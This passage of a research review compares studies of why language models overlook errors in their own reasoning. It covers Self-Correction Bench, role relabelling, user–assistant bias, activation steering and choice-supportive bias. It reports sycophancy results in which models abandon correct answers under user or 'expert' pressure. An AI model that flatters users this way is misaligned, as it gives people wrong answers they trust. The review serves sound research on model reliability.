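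*Self-Correction Bench* also doesn't show that "Wait" is a general remedy, because every item in it contains an error, so a model that changed its answer whenever it saw the word would do well. In ordinary use, many answers are right to begin with. Huang and colleagues had already found that GPT-3.5, when asked to reconsider, made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. *one axis no brake* describes a similar problem in six model families, where changing a model's internal activity altered how often it revised its answers but did not make it better at choosing which ones to revise. The best available signal of whether a model's answer was correct scored between 0.64 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fair test of "Wait" would add it to correct answers as well and count how many the model then got wrong.

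### An open invitation to stop

In *Self-Correction Bench*, the model has to reply to an external error, but it can stop after an internal one, and nobody asks it to check its answer. In the training examples, the assistant's turn normally ends after a finished answer such as "The answer is 3."

This difference seems to explain some of the results. Claude Sonnet 4 had a larger blind spot on the trivial questions (57.2%) than on school maths (32.8%) or harder maths (34.4%). Qwen3-14B recovered from 25.4% of the internal errors in harder maths but almost none in the trivial questions. Questions about the alphabet can't have been harder for either model than counting seatings at a circular table, so it's more likely that a one-line answer leaves nothing more to write. Other models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout, did much better on the trivial questions than on the maths, so this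 can't be the whole explanation.

Adding "Wait" doesn't settle the matter, because the word both suggests that something is wrong and leaves the reply unfinished, so the model has to keep writing. All three words that Tsui compared do both. Adding neutral text that kept the reply open without suggesting a mistake would show how much of the blind spot comes from stopping early.

The experiment by Silver and colleagues partly fills this gap. They inserted errors into unfinished solutions that the models then had to continue, and most of the models still lost much of their accuracy. But the experiment had no condition that presented the errors as text from another source, so the models may have lost accuracy because the errors were hard to notice in any text.

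Chen and colleagues controlled for the missing invitation by ending every version of their test with the same request to check the reasoning. When the false claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B explicitly rejected it in none of 30 maths problems, and Qwen2.5-72B in 16.7%. Both rejected it far more often when the researchers also presented the claim in a separate message from another source. So an invitation to check isn't enough to remove the difference. But unlike Tsui, Chen and colleagues don't count silent repairs as corrections, so their results don't show how much the blind spot would shrink if Tsui asked for a check in both conditions.

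### Errors the models really made

Tsui also tested three small models on mistakes they had made themselves, taken from two existing collections, one of faulty maths solutions and one that also included factual errors. Tsui put each mistake in a user's message to the model that had made it. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. When Tsui left out two sources of very difficult competition problems, the figure for maths errors in the first collection was 10.5% to 12.5%.

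The blind spot formula is uninformative here because the collections contain only errors the models left uncorrected. Accuracy in the internal condition is therefore zero by definition, and the formula gives 100% whenever a model catches even one error externally. Tsui instead reports only the share caught externally and treats it as a lower bound on the share the models had the knowledge to catch. The true share could be higher because a model may also fail to use its knowledge when the error is in a user's message.

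The figure is less reliable as a measure of leniency. Tsui counts a reply as correct if it ends with the right answer, so a model could succeed by ignoring the faulty solution and solving the problem again. Models often get a question wrong on one attempt and right on another, and the test includes only questions the model had already got wrong, so almost any second attempt would improve on the first. To show that the external placement made the difference, the test would also need to measure how often a model succeeds when it retries the question without seeing its earlier mistake. The samples are also small. The lowest figure, 4.3%, comes from 138 errors and has a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points.

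These results help to explain why the 64.5% average isn't a rate of failure in everyday use. It measures how much of a model's success on external errors disappears when the errors are internal, and that proportion can be large even when the model corrects few external errors. In harder maths, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 18.1% of external errors and 2.0% of internal ones, which gives a blind spot of 88.9%. But moving the error to the user's message raised its success by only about 16 percentage points. In the other cases it failed wherever the error was.

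The average blind spot also depends on which errors the experimenter chooses. The models can correct most of the injected errors in *Self-Correction Bench* when these are presented as a user's, but far fewer of the errors they really made. Llama-3.1-8B had an average blind spot of about 90% on the injected errors. In the first collection of its own maths mistakes, it solved about 27 of 274 problems when Tsui presented the mistake as a user's. For the other 247, changing where the mistake appeared made no difference.

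## The view that the message role decides what gets corrected

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues argued that models fail to correct themselves largely because of the role label the chat template puts on a claim, not because they can't check the claim. If this is right, the software that runs an agent could get a model to reject its own false claim, without further training, by showing it the claim again under a different label.

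### One false claim in five versions of a conversation

Chen and colleagues call their method role relabelling. They take a model's own step-by-step solution, add a false claim to it as another piece of the model's reasoning, and let the model continue for two turns. They keep only the tasks in which the model doesn't correct the claim. They then run each of these tasks in five versions, all ending with the same request to audit the reasoning and identify and correct any wrong result.

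In the baseline version, the false claim appears only in the model's own reasoning. The other four versions leave it there and add a second copy just before the request:

- a user's message that contains only the claim
- a user's message that contains "Wait," and then the claim
- a result from a calculator tool
- a system message with the claim between tags that read "memory", as if the software had retrieved it from stored notes

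A program compares a digital fingerprint of each copy with that of the original and discards the trial if even one character differs. The wording of the claim therefore can't explain any difference in the replies.

The researchers used three kinds of problem, each with a false claim. In school maths problems, the claim gave a wrong value. In puzzles they generated themselves about the order of five items, the claim reversed two items that weren't next to each other, so the model had to follow several clues to check it. In an existing set of multiple-choice logic questions, the claim named a wrong option. They tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 tasks in each. Qwen2.5-72B judged whether each reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

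In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one of the new labels significantly raised the rate of explicit rejection. The largest gain in each ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of the ten remain significant under a stricter test that accounts for the study's 48 comparisons. The table gives the rates for every combination except those with reasoning models.

| Model and problem type | Own reasoning only | Also in a user's message | Also as a tool result | Also in system memory |
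|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, maths | 66.7% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 90.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, maths | 30.0% | 96.7% | not possible | 96.7% |
| Phi-4-14B, maths | 20.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
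| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering puzzles | 0.0% | 80.0% | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0.0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice logic | 66.7% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

Gemma-3's chat template has no tool role and drops tool messages. It also turns system messages into user messages, which is why the model's rates for those two roles are the same.

The system memory label worked best in most of the maths tests, while a plain user message worked best on the ordering puzzles. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model rejects a claim most readily when the claim suits the kind of message it appears in, and bare arithmetic is an odd thing for a user to send. Not every external label helped. When Llama-3.3-70B saw a false sum presented as a calculator's result, it rejected the sum in only one of 30 tasks.

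Adding "Wait," before the claim in the user's message raised the rejection rate in only two of the 12 combinations. Chen and colleagues conclude that the word is incidental and that the role matters most. But when Tsui added "Wait" to the model's own turn, it prompted many corrections, so a model can correct its own text without a change of role.

### From the model's own reasoning to system memory

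Copying a claim into a new message changes its message role and also separates it from the text around it. To measure the two effects, Chen and colleagues took Qwen2.5-72B's 30 maths tasks and changed the claim's presentation in steps.

| How the claim appears | Explicit rejection |
|---|---|
| Only in the model's own reasoning | 16.7% |
| Repeated in square brackets | 33.3% |
| Repeated after the word "NOTE:" | 36.7% |
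| Repeated between tags that read "x", with no role | 40.0% |
| Repeated in a system message, between tags that read "memory" | 70.0% |

They attribute the rise from 16.7% to 40.0% to the visible boundary around the claim and the further rise to 70.0% to the role.

However, the last step changes both the role and the word in the tags. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues kept the system role and varied only the word. The rate was 63.3% with "retrieved", 53.3% with "context" or "reference", 50.0% with "note" and 30.0% with the nonsense word "xqzy". A system message with a meaningless tag therefore did no better than tags with no role. The extra 30 points seem to require a word that identifies the kind of text in the tags. They might also require the system role, but Chen and colleagues didn't try the "memory" tags without it.

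The other roles also added little for this model. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 43.3% of the claims in a user's message or a tool result, one task more than with the "x" tags. A user's message had a much larger effect on Llama-3.3-70B, raising its rejection rate from 0% to 60.0%. But the researchers tested the intermediate steps only on Qwen2.5-72B, so brackets alone might account for much of Llama's increase too.

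The 70.0% is also the highest of several results. Chen and colleagues tried four other wordings of the final request, and the gain from system memory ranged from 6.7 to 40.0 points, compared with 53.3 for the original wording. The gain was smallest when the request told the model to point out any wrong value "by name", a wording that doubled the baseline to 33.3% by itself. Qwen2.5-72B also judged its own replies in these tests. When Llama-3.3-70B judged a sample of them again, the two models agreed on 82.5%, compared with 90% to 97.5% for replies by other models. In 14 of their 15 disagreements across all the samples, only Qwen counted the reply as an explicit rejection.

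### Why a separate claim might be easier to reject

Repeating the claim shortly before the model replies explains little of the second copy's effect. Chen and colleagues tested this by putting the second copy in the same position but inside the model's own reasoning. The rejection rate was 23.3%, only two tasks above the baseline.

The label might instead work by making the model more suspicious. To test this, the researchers left the claim in the model's reasoning and replaced the request for an audit with a general warning. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 3.3% of the claims when warned that earlier thoughts may contain errors, and none when warned that the arithmetic may be wrong. It rejected 23.3% when told to restate its intermediate results and then verify them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the judge counts only errors that the model names, and none of these prompts, as Chen and colleagues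 quote them, includes an instruction to name one.

Chen and colleagues also tried established methods that make a model reason more. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its answer and then rewrites it. In Chain-of-Verification, it writes questions about its results and answers each one in a fresh context. In this batch, Qwen2.5-72B scored 30.0% at baseline and 80.0% with system memory, but only 6.7% with Self-Refine and 10.0% with Chain-of-Verification. They explain that both methods led Qwen to recalculate without mentioning the false value. More reasoning did help GPT-4o, which scored 63.2% with Self-Refine and 72.2% with system memory.

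Chen and colleagues explain these results with an idea they call addressability. They argue that a model rejects a claim when it can treat the claim as a separate object that it can name and reply to. Instruction tuning, which is training on example dialogues, gives a model a lot of practice in replying to users, tools and system messages, but little in replying to a sentence in its own reasoning. When someone asks the model to audit that reasoning, it does what it has practised and works the problem out again. When the same claim arrives as a memory, the model can write that the memory is incorrect and explain why.

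This explanation overlaps with Tsui's, because in both the cause is a gap in the training examples. Tsui thinks the examples lack corrections in the assistant's turn, while Chen and colleagues think they don't teach a model to treat its own sentences as something to answer. Addressability fits the stepwise results better than role alone, since brackets make a claim easier to refer to without changing its role.

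The view that the message role decides what gets corrected also fits one result on timing. When Chen and colleagues added the second copy one turn later for Llama-3.3-70B, the gain from system memory was 93 points instead of 87. If models mainly defended what they had already written, a false claim should become harder to reject once the model has continued past it.

But so far addressability is mostly a name for the pattern in the replies, because nobody has measured it separately from the rejections it is meant to explain. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of it inside Qwen2.5-72B by training a simple classifier on the activity in the model's last layer to predict whether the model would reject a claim. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time, the same as always guessing the more common outcome.

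### Rejecting the claim and getting the answer right

Relabelling had no reliable effect on the final answers. When the wrong claim appeared only in its own reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B named the error in 16.7% of the maths tasks but gave the right final answer in 76.7%. Llama-3.3-70B never named the error and gave the right final answer in 70.0%. Relabelling changed these final-answer scores by −13.3 to +16.7 percentage points. None of the changes was statistically significant, although 30 tasks are too few to detect a small effect.

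Llama-3.3-70B gave fewer right answers when it rejected the false value more often. When the false value appeared as a tool result, the model rejected it in 3.3% of the tasks and gave the right answer in 86.7%. When the value appeared in system memory, the model rejected it in 86.7% of the tasks and gave the right answer in 56.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that explicitly replaces a value sometimes commits to a wrong replacement.

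In these tests, relabelling mainly changed whether the model reported the error. Both models could usually do the arithmetic once someone asked them to check, so the tests don't show that the label lets a model do arithmetic it otherwise couldn't.

Chen and colleagues kept only the tasks in which the model had already failed to correct the claim, so the percentages don't show how often models overlook errors in ordinary use. This selection doesn't create the differences between labels, since the same tasks appear in all five versions. All the claims in the tests were false, so a model that rejected everything in a "memory" tag, true or false, would score 100%. The researchers point out that they haven't measured how often relabelling makes a model reject a correct claim.

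Another of their experiments did find a large difference in final answers. They took maths tasks that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly and introduced a false claim. When the claim appeared in the model's own reasoning, the model adopted it in its final answer 83.3% of the time. When it came from a user, a tool or system memory, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B adopted it at most 3.3% of the time, about as often as they reached the same wrong answer with no false claim in the conversation. This resistance to external claims depends on the model's instructions.

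The 83.3% figure seems to conflict with the relabelling tests, in which Qwen2.5-72B usually reached the right answer despite a false claim in its own reasoning. The most likely reason is that the researchers told the model to look for wrong results in the relabelling tests, which leads it to recalculate, but used a more neutral prompt in the other experiment. A model may build on its own false statement by default but quietly recalculate when someone asks for a check. However, the tasks also differed, and Chen and colleagues didn't compare the two prompts on the same tasks. If the prompts do explain the conflict, the role does affect final answers when nobody asks for a check, as in Tsui's tests.

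### False claims that models accept from others

Models don't always resist false claims from outside. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6) multiple-choice exam questions that the models could answer correctly. The researchers added a statement supporting the wrong option that another model found most plausible.

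The models often switched to the wrong option, whether the statement came from the user, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. They switched more often when the source seemed more reliable, and lookup tool results were especially persuasive. Shapira and colleagues also ran a mixed test, where half the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had first got wrong. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's suggestions and 98% of those from a credible source. Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%.

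An external label can therefore lead a model to give up a correct answer as well as to reject a false claim. These results probably differ from those of Chen and colleagues because the claims differ in how easily the model can check them. The model can redo a multiplication in one line, but on a difficult exam question it may have only its own first answer to weigh against what an expert says.

Pan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, removed the possibility of checking altogether. In their test conversations, the user and the assistant give conflicting values to the same item. The user might say that a letter stands for one number, for example, and the assistant that it stands for another. The researchers then ask the model for the value. They balance the order, so that the user speaks last as often as the assistant does. The score is:

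user–assistant bias = (answers that match the user − answers that match the assistant) ÷ (all answers that match either)

The score runs from −1, if the model always repeats the assistant's value, to 1, if it always repeats the user's. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored close to 0.8, so they repeated the user's value about nine times out of ten. Claude 4 and GPT-5 models showed little or no bias. The July 2026 version of the study covers 52 models. Pan and colleagues report that most of the instruction-tuned ones strongly favoured the user's value, while base models and reasoning models were close to neutral.

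Training can change this bias. When Pan and colleagues trained two small models on people's preferences between answers, both models favoured the user more. Training on written reasoning had the opposite effect. A few hundred training steps on conversations like those in the test were enough to move a model's bias in either direction.

Chen and colleagues see the same asymmetry in these results as in their own, but the two kinds of test measure different things. Pan and colleagues use numbers that someone has just assigned to letters. Such a number can't be wrong, so their test measures whom the model believes when it has no other evidence. If models corrected whatever they trusted less, a model that prefers the user's statements would correct itself more readily than it corrects the user, but the tests of self-correction find the opposite. The two effects can also occur separately. Claude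 Sonnet 4 had almost no bias towards the user in Pan and colleagues' test, yet its rate of explicit rejection rose from 53.3% to 93.3% when Chen and colleagues repeated the false claim in a user's message.

### The role inside the model

Tsui looked for the effect of the role in the internal activity of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At each token, every layer of a model produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Tsui recorded this list at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's own turn and once with it in the user's message. Tsui then averaged the difference over the N errors:

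d = (1/N) × Σ (h_internal − h_external)

Here h is the list of numbers in each condition, and Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. To test whether d affects correction, Tsui gave the models internal errors and subtracted a multiple of d at the last token of each error, in layer 13 only. This moves the model's internal state towards the one it would have if a user had written the error, without changing the text. As a control, Tsui subtracted a random vector of the same size.

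The table shows how often the models recovered when Tsui subtracted three times d. Tsui calculated d from the school maths set alone and used it on all three sets.

| Model and question set | Internal error | Minus 3 × d | Minus a random direction | External error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trivial questions | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 1.9% | 25.8% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
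| Llama-3.1-8B, harder maths | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivial questions | 55.9% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school maths | 19.0% | 31.4% | 19.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harder maths | 14.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% | 57.6% |

The models recovered significantly more often than with the random direction in every case except Qwen2.5-7B on the trivial questions, where its blind spot was already small. So changing how a model represents the error's place in the conversation can make it correct the error, and a direction calculated from one kind of problem works on others.

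In school maths, the change closed only about 38% of the gap between internal and external errors for Llama-3.1-8B and 18% for Qwen2.5-7B. Subtracting d once, which removes the whole average difference between the two conditions, raised Llama's accuracy only from 1.9% to 3.4%. But Tsui altered only one token in one layer, so the model could still infer the role from the rest of the text. With a stronger change of five times d, Qwen2.5-7B reached 60.8% in school maths, but Llama-3.1-8B fell back to 27.3% on the trivial questions.

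"Wait" seems to work through a different mechanism. Tsui measured how far the word moved each model's internal state along d. On average, the shift was equivalent to subtracting 0.09 times d in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.01 times d in Qwen2.5-7B, which is far too little to explain the corrections that followed. The message role therefore seems to be only one of at least two influences on correction.

Part of d may also represent whether it is time to begin a reply, rather than the role, because, as Tsui acknowledges, the two conditions also differ in whether the model is starting a reply or continuing one. When Tsui subtracted five times d, Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new assistant message before it corrected the error, as if a user had just finished speaking. The tests by Chen and colleagues are less open to this objection, because the model starts a new reply in all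 five versions.

Many models may not represent their own role as special. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same neutral descriptions in an assistant, a user or a system message and compared the internal activity of 25 open models. Activity for the assistant version was distinct from activity for the other two in 13 models but not in the remaining 12.

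Seven of the 13 models could also identify the assistant's message as their own when asked who had written it. Li and colleagues then edited the internal activity of six of these models. They replaced the part that marked the message as the model's own with the values for a user's message. The models almost entirely stopped identifying the message as their own, but still answered at least 93% of unrelated questions correctly.

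Li and colleagues didn't test whether the models corrected errors. If leniency depends on this internal mark, the 12 models without it should be less lenient towards text in their own turn. Running Tsui's test on Qwen3.8-27B, which has the mark, and Qwen3.6-27B, which has the same architecture but not the mark, would check this directly.

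## The view that models favour an answer once they have committed to it

People often become surer of an option after choosing it, even when they have learned nothing new about it. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues argue in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* that language models have a similar bias. They released the study in July 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2026. If they are right, a model that keeps a wrong answer does so because it has already chosen it, and it would keep a right answer for the same reason.

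### The same question with the first answer shown or hidden

The July 2025 version mainly tests Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities. In one question, the model chooses whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees by answering a or b. The researchers then build a second prompt from the question, the model's reply and a new message from the user. The reply shows the letter the model chose in half of the trials and "xx" in the other half.

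The user's message describes a fictional adviser, presented as another language model trained on the same data. It gives the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%, and its answer, which agrees with Gemma's, disagrees with it or is blank. The researchers set this answer without regard to which latitude is right. Gemma can then keep or change its original answer. Each question appears in 36 versions, which combine two ways of presenting the first answer, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy.

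Replacing the letter with "xx" removes every trace of the first choice from the model's input, but the researchers still know what the model chose and how confident it was. They couldn't do this with people, who remember their choices. When the answer is hidden and the advice is blank, any change must come from chance in how the software picks tokens or from small differences in wording. Comparing this baseline with the version that shows the answer almost completely isolates the effect of seeing it, though the hidden version also includes an explanation of the "xx".

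To measure confidence, Kumaran and colleagues use the model's raw scores for the two letters, x_a and x_b, just before it writes one of them:

confidence in a = exp(x_a/τ) ÷ (exp(x_a/τ) + exp(x_b/τ))

A larger τ brings the result closer to one half. For Gemma they set τ to 3.3, the value at which confidence best matched accuracy on 40,000 other questions. The model answered 75.6% of those questions correctly. They then track the model's confidence in its first choice, even if it later switches.

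Gemma changed 32.5% of its answers when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. After disagreement, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the answer was visible and the adviser agreed or gave no answer, Gemma never changed its mind. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three other models behaved similarly:

| Model | Fewer changed answers when the first is visible | Changed after disagreement, first answer hidden | Changed after disagreement, first answer visible | Rise in confidence |
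|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% | 0.14 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available |

GPT-4o and o1-preview answered harder questions, in which the two latitudes were closer together. A fifth model, a small one from DeepSeek, changed its answer more often after agreement than after disagreement, so the researchers didn't analyse it further.

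When GPT-4o received blank advice, it changed 0.7% of its earlier answers if it could see them and 35.2% if they were hidden from it. When the advice disagreed with its answers, it gave up most of them whether or not it could see them.

The rise in confidence isn't independent evidence of the bias, because the confidence score comes from the same probabilities that determine which letter the model writes. Anything that makes the model more likely to repeat "b" also raises its confidence score for "b". Asking the model to state its confidence in words would have been a better check.

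### How far advice should move a model

Kumaran and colleagues compare the models with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose a model is 80% confident in b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy says a. If b is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If a is right, the adviser is correct, which happens 70% of the time. The new confidence in b should be:

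(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The model should therefore become less sure but keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B's confidence fell after disagreement by an average of 2.58 times as much as the ideal reasoner's. In this example, a drop of that size would leave its confidence at about 0.37, and it would switch answers. If the same adviser had agreed, confidence should have risen from 0.80 to 0.90. Gemma's response to agreement was close to ideal, at 1.095 times the correct amount.

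The average ratio of 2.58 needs some care because the ratio can become very large when the ideal change is small, and it is undefined for an adviser with 50% accuracy, where the ideal change is zero. The formula also assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's, although according to the prompt both trained on the same data. If they tend to make the same mistakes, agreement should count for less than it does in the formula.

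The confidence levels at which Gemma switched answers give clearer evidence of overreaction. An ideal reasoner switches only if its confidence in its answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser is right 50% of the time, it would never abandon an answer it thought more likely than not. With such an adviser and its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 0.77. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 0.92 and 0.96.

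If about three-quarters of Gemma's first answers were right, as on the 40,000 other questions, then switching 85% of them turned at least 60 in every 100 from right to wrong. With the answer visible, Gemma switched only 39.2% of its answers, so it kept many right ones even though the adviser was designed to disagree.

The next table shows how far each model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal. Positive numbers mean the model was too confident.

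| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| Blank | Visible | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Agrees | Hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agrees | Visible | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Disagrees | Visible | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

Gemma 3 27B's result in the last row is almost perfect only because two errors cancel out. Seeing its own answer makes the model too confident, and disagreement then lowers its confidence too much. When Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing the answer, Gemma 3 12B still reacted to disagreement about twice as strongly as it should have.

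They suggest that training on people's preferences may make models too deferential, or sycophantic. But a deferential model would normally give too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement, and these models hardly overweighted agreement. Deference also can't explain why seeing the letter it chose makes a model keep its answer when the adviser gives no answer.

A model that is shown its own answer and simply invited to change it will almost always keep it, but an objection from a worthless source may be enough to make it switch. A change of answer after criticism is therefore weak evidence that the model has found a mistake.

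### Copying and other simple causes

A model might keep its answer just because it copies the letter shown to it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two two-digit numbers was even, a question it could always answer correctly. In some trials they replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answer. These averages include trials where the adviser endorsed the wrong answer, so the advice may account for some of the remaining errors.

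So the model doesn't copy the letter without reading the question. It may still copy when it is unsure, and the control can't detect this because it uses a question the model answers easily. Questions about latitude are harder, and the model could fall back on the answer already in the prompt. Swapping the labels of the two options in the second prompt would help to settle this, because a model that favoured its earlier choice would then have to write the other letter.

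The 74.5% is also well above the average for Tsui's models on trivial errors in their own turn. The models and questions differ, and the models here also got a new message inviting them to change their answer, which Tsui's did not.

A model might also rely more on text in its prompt than on facts it learned in training. To control for this, Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed their latitudes in the prompt, where the first answer also appeared. The model changed 33.2% of its answers when the first was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible. According to the main text, this gap doesn't differ significantly from the original one, but according to a figure caption, it is significantly smaller. Either way, most of the effect remained. However, finding one city among 400 takes more work than reading a single letter, so the visible answer may still have been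 easier to use.

In a further control, the effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. The effect also occurs with questions that aren't about latitudes. The researchers fitted a statistical formula to Gemma's answers on four-option factual questions, using its initial confidence, the advice and whether the first answer was visible. The same formula accurately predicted Gemma's behaviour on school maths.

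### Essays about Vladimir Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tests GPT-4o for a related effect. It uses a test from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. People who write an essay for a position they oppose often move towards that position afterwards, especially if they believe they chose to write it.

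The researchers had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution as a control. They then told it to disregard the essay, give its "true perceptions", and rate Putin on four seven-point scales. The larger of their two studies had 900 trials. In half of the prompts, they ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the rest, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful.

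GPT-4o rated Putin higher after writing a positive essay about him and lower after writing a negative one. The gap was 3.23 standard deviations when the prompt gave an order and 4.18 when it offered a choice, far larger than the gaps in studies of people. Offering a choice made a difference of 0.98 standard deviations after positive essays but only 0.25 after negative ones, and the smaller difference wasn't significant on the numerical ratings alone. Lehr and colleagues attribute the imbalance to a slight general rise in ratings whenever the prompt offered a choice.

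They accept that the essay itself may explain much of the shift, but argue that it can't explain why choice matters. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the essays, and found that differences in quality and tone didn't account for the effect. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional counterpart to a human sense of self, but stress that this doesn't imply consciousness.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times and added conversations in which the user supplied the essay instead of the model writing it. The ratings moved toward the essay's position in both cases, so an essay can affect the model's ratings even if the model didn't write it. Cummins and colleagues also point out that small changes in a prompt can greatly alter a model's output, and that the effect of choice could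 be an example of this.

Cummins and colleagues varied who wrote the essay but not whether the model had a choice, so they didn't test the effect Lehr and colleagues base their claim on. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues responded that they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, and offered new data that they say invalidate the criticism. A good way to settle the dispute would be to repeat the study with many wordings of both the instruction to write the essay and the one that offers a choice. If the effect appeared with only some wordings, choice would probably not be the cause.

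*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) lends some support to both sides. It found that choice-supportive bias grows when agents "perceive they are in control", but also that it varies greatly with how the researcher writes the prompt.

The criticism applies less to the latitude experiments, because the letter b has none of the arguments or tone through which an essay can influence a reader, whoever wrote it.

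### Whether commitment is a cause or a label

Commitment explains little about why a model keeps its answer if the only sign of commitment is that the model keeps it. Kumaran and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Models may have a drive to stay consistent with themselves, or the visible answer may serve as a stand-in for the evidence that led to it.

This view draws on an experiment in which people judged which way a field of moving dots was heading and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards their earlier judgement. One explanation is that people save effort by settling on a choice and dropping the alternatives. This explanation doesn't transfer easily to a model, which processes the whole question again whether or not its first answer is visible.

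In the second account, the model counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.75 in b, sees that it answered b earlier, and treats this as advice from an independent source with 75% accuracy. By Bayes' rule, its confidence would rise to 0.90. The overconfidence of 0.21 that Gemma 3 12B showed with blank advice would raise it from 0.75 to 0.96, so double counting could produce much of the effect without any drive for consistency. Unlike the other account, this one predicts that the effect should shrink if the model is told in the prompt that its first answers are usually wrong. Kumaran and colleagues didn't test this.

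Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that Gemma 3 27B estimates its confidence in an answer at the line break just after it, before anyone asks for an estimate. When they replaced the internal activity there with activity from a less confident answer, the model reported less confidence. They supplied the answers in the prompt, but the model's internal state is the same as if it had just generated them. Any commitment a model has to an answer must therefore be computed from the text.

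*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) comes closer to measuring commitment separately. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later they saw each answer again and either gave it to an imaginary user or replied "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Gemma 4 31B, internal activity recorded just after the answer predicted the later decision with a score of about 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. Changing the activity in a direction linked to reported confidence also changed the decisions.

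Researchers can thus detect a model's readiness to stand by an answer before the model acts on it. But Kumaran always showed the models their answers, so the study can't show whether giving an answer increases that readiness. The models may have favoured some answers from the start. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that models often give the same wrong answer after full written reasoning as without any, and attributes this to a preference that exists before the reasoning begins. Repeating a wrong answer is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model has become committed to it.

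If models had a general drive to defend their choices, it should also appear when a choice turns out badly. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested this by giving OpenAI's o4-mini a classic experiment on whether people put more money into failing projects. In the role of a finance executive, the model gave $10 million to one of two company divisions. It then learned how that division had done and split another $20 million between the two. In other trials, a predecessor had made the first decision.

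When the chosen division had done badly, o4-mini gave it an average of $4.65 million if the model had made the original decision and $5.18 million if the predecessor had. People typically give more when they made the original decision themselves. The model had five years of results to consider, whereas Gemma had learned nothing new about the latitude, so commitment might affect a model only when it has little other evidence.

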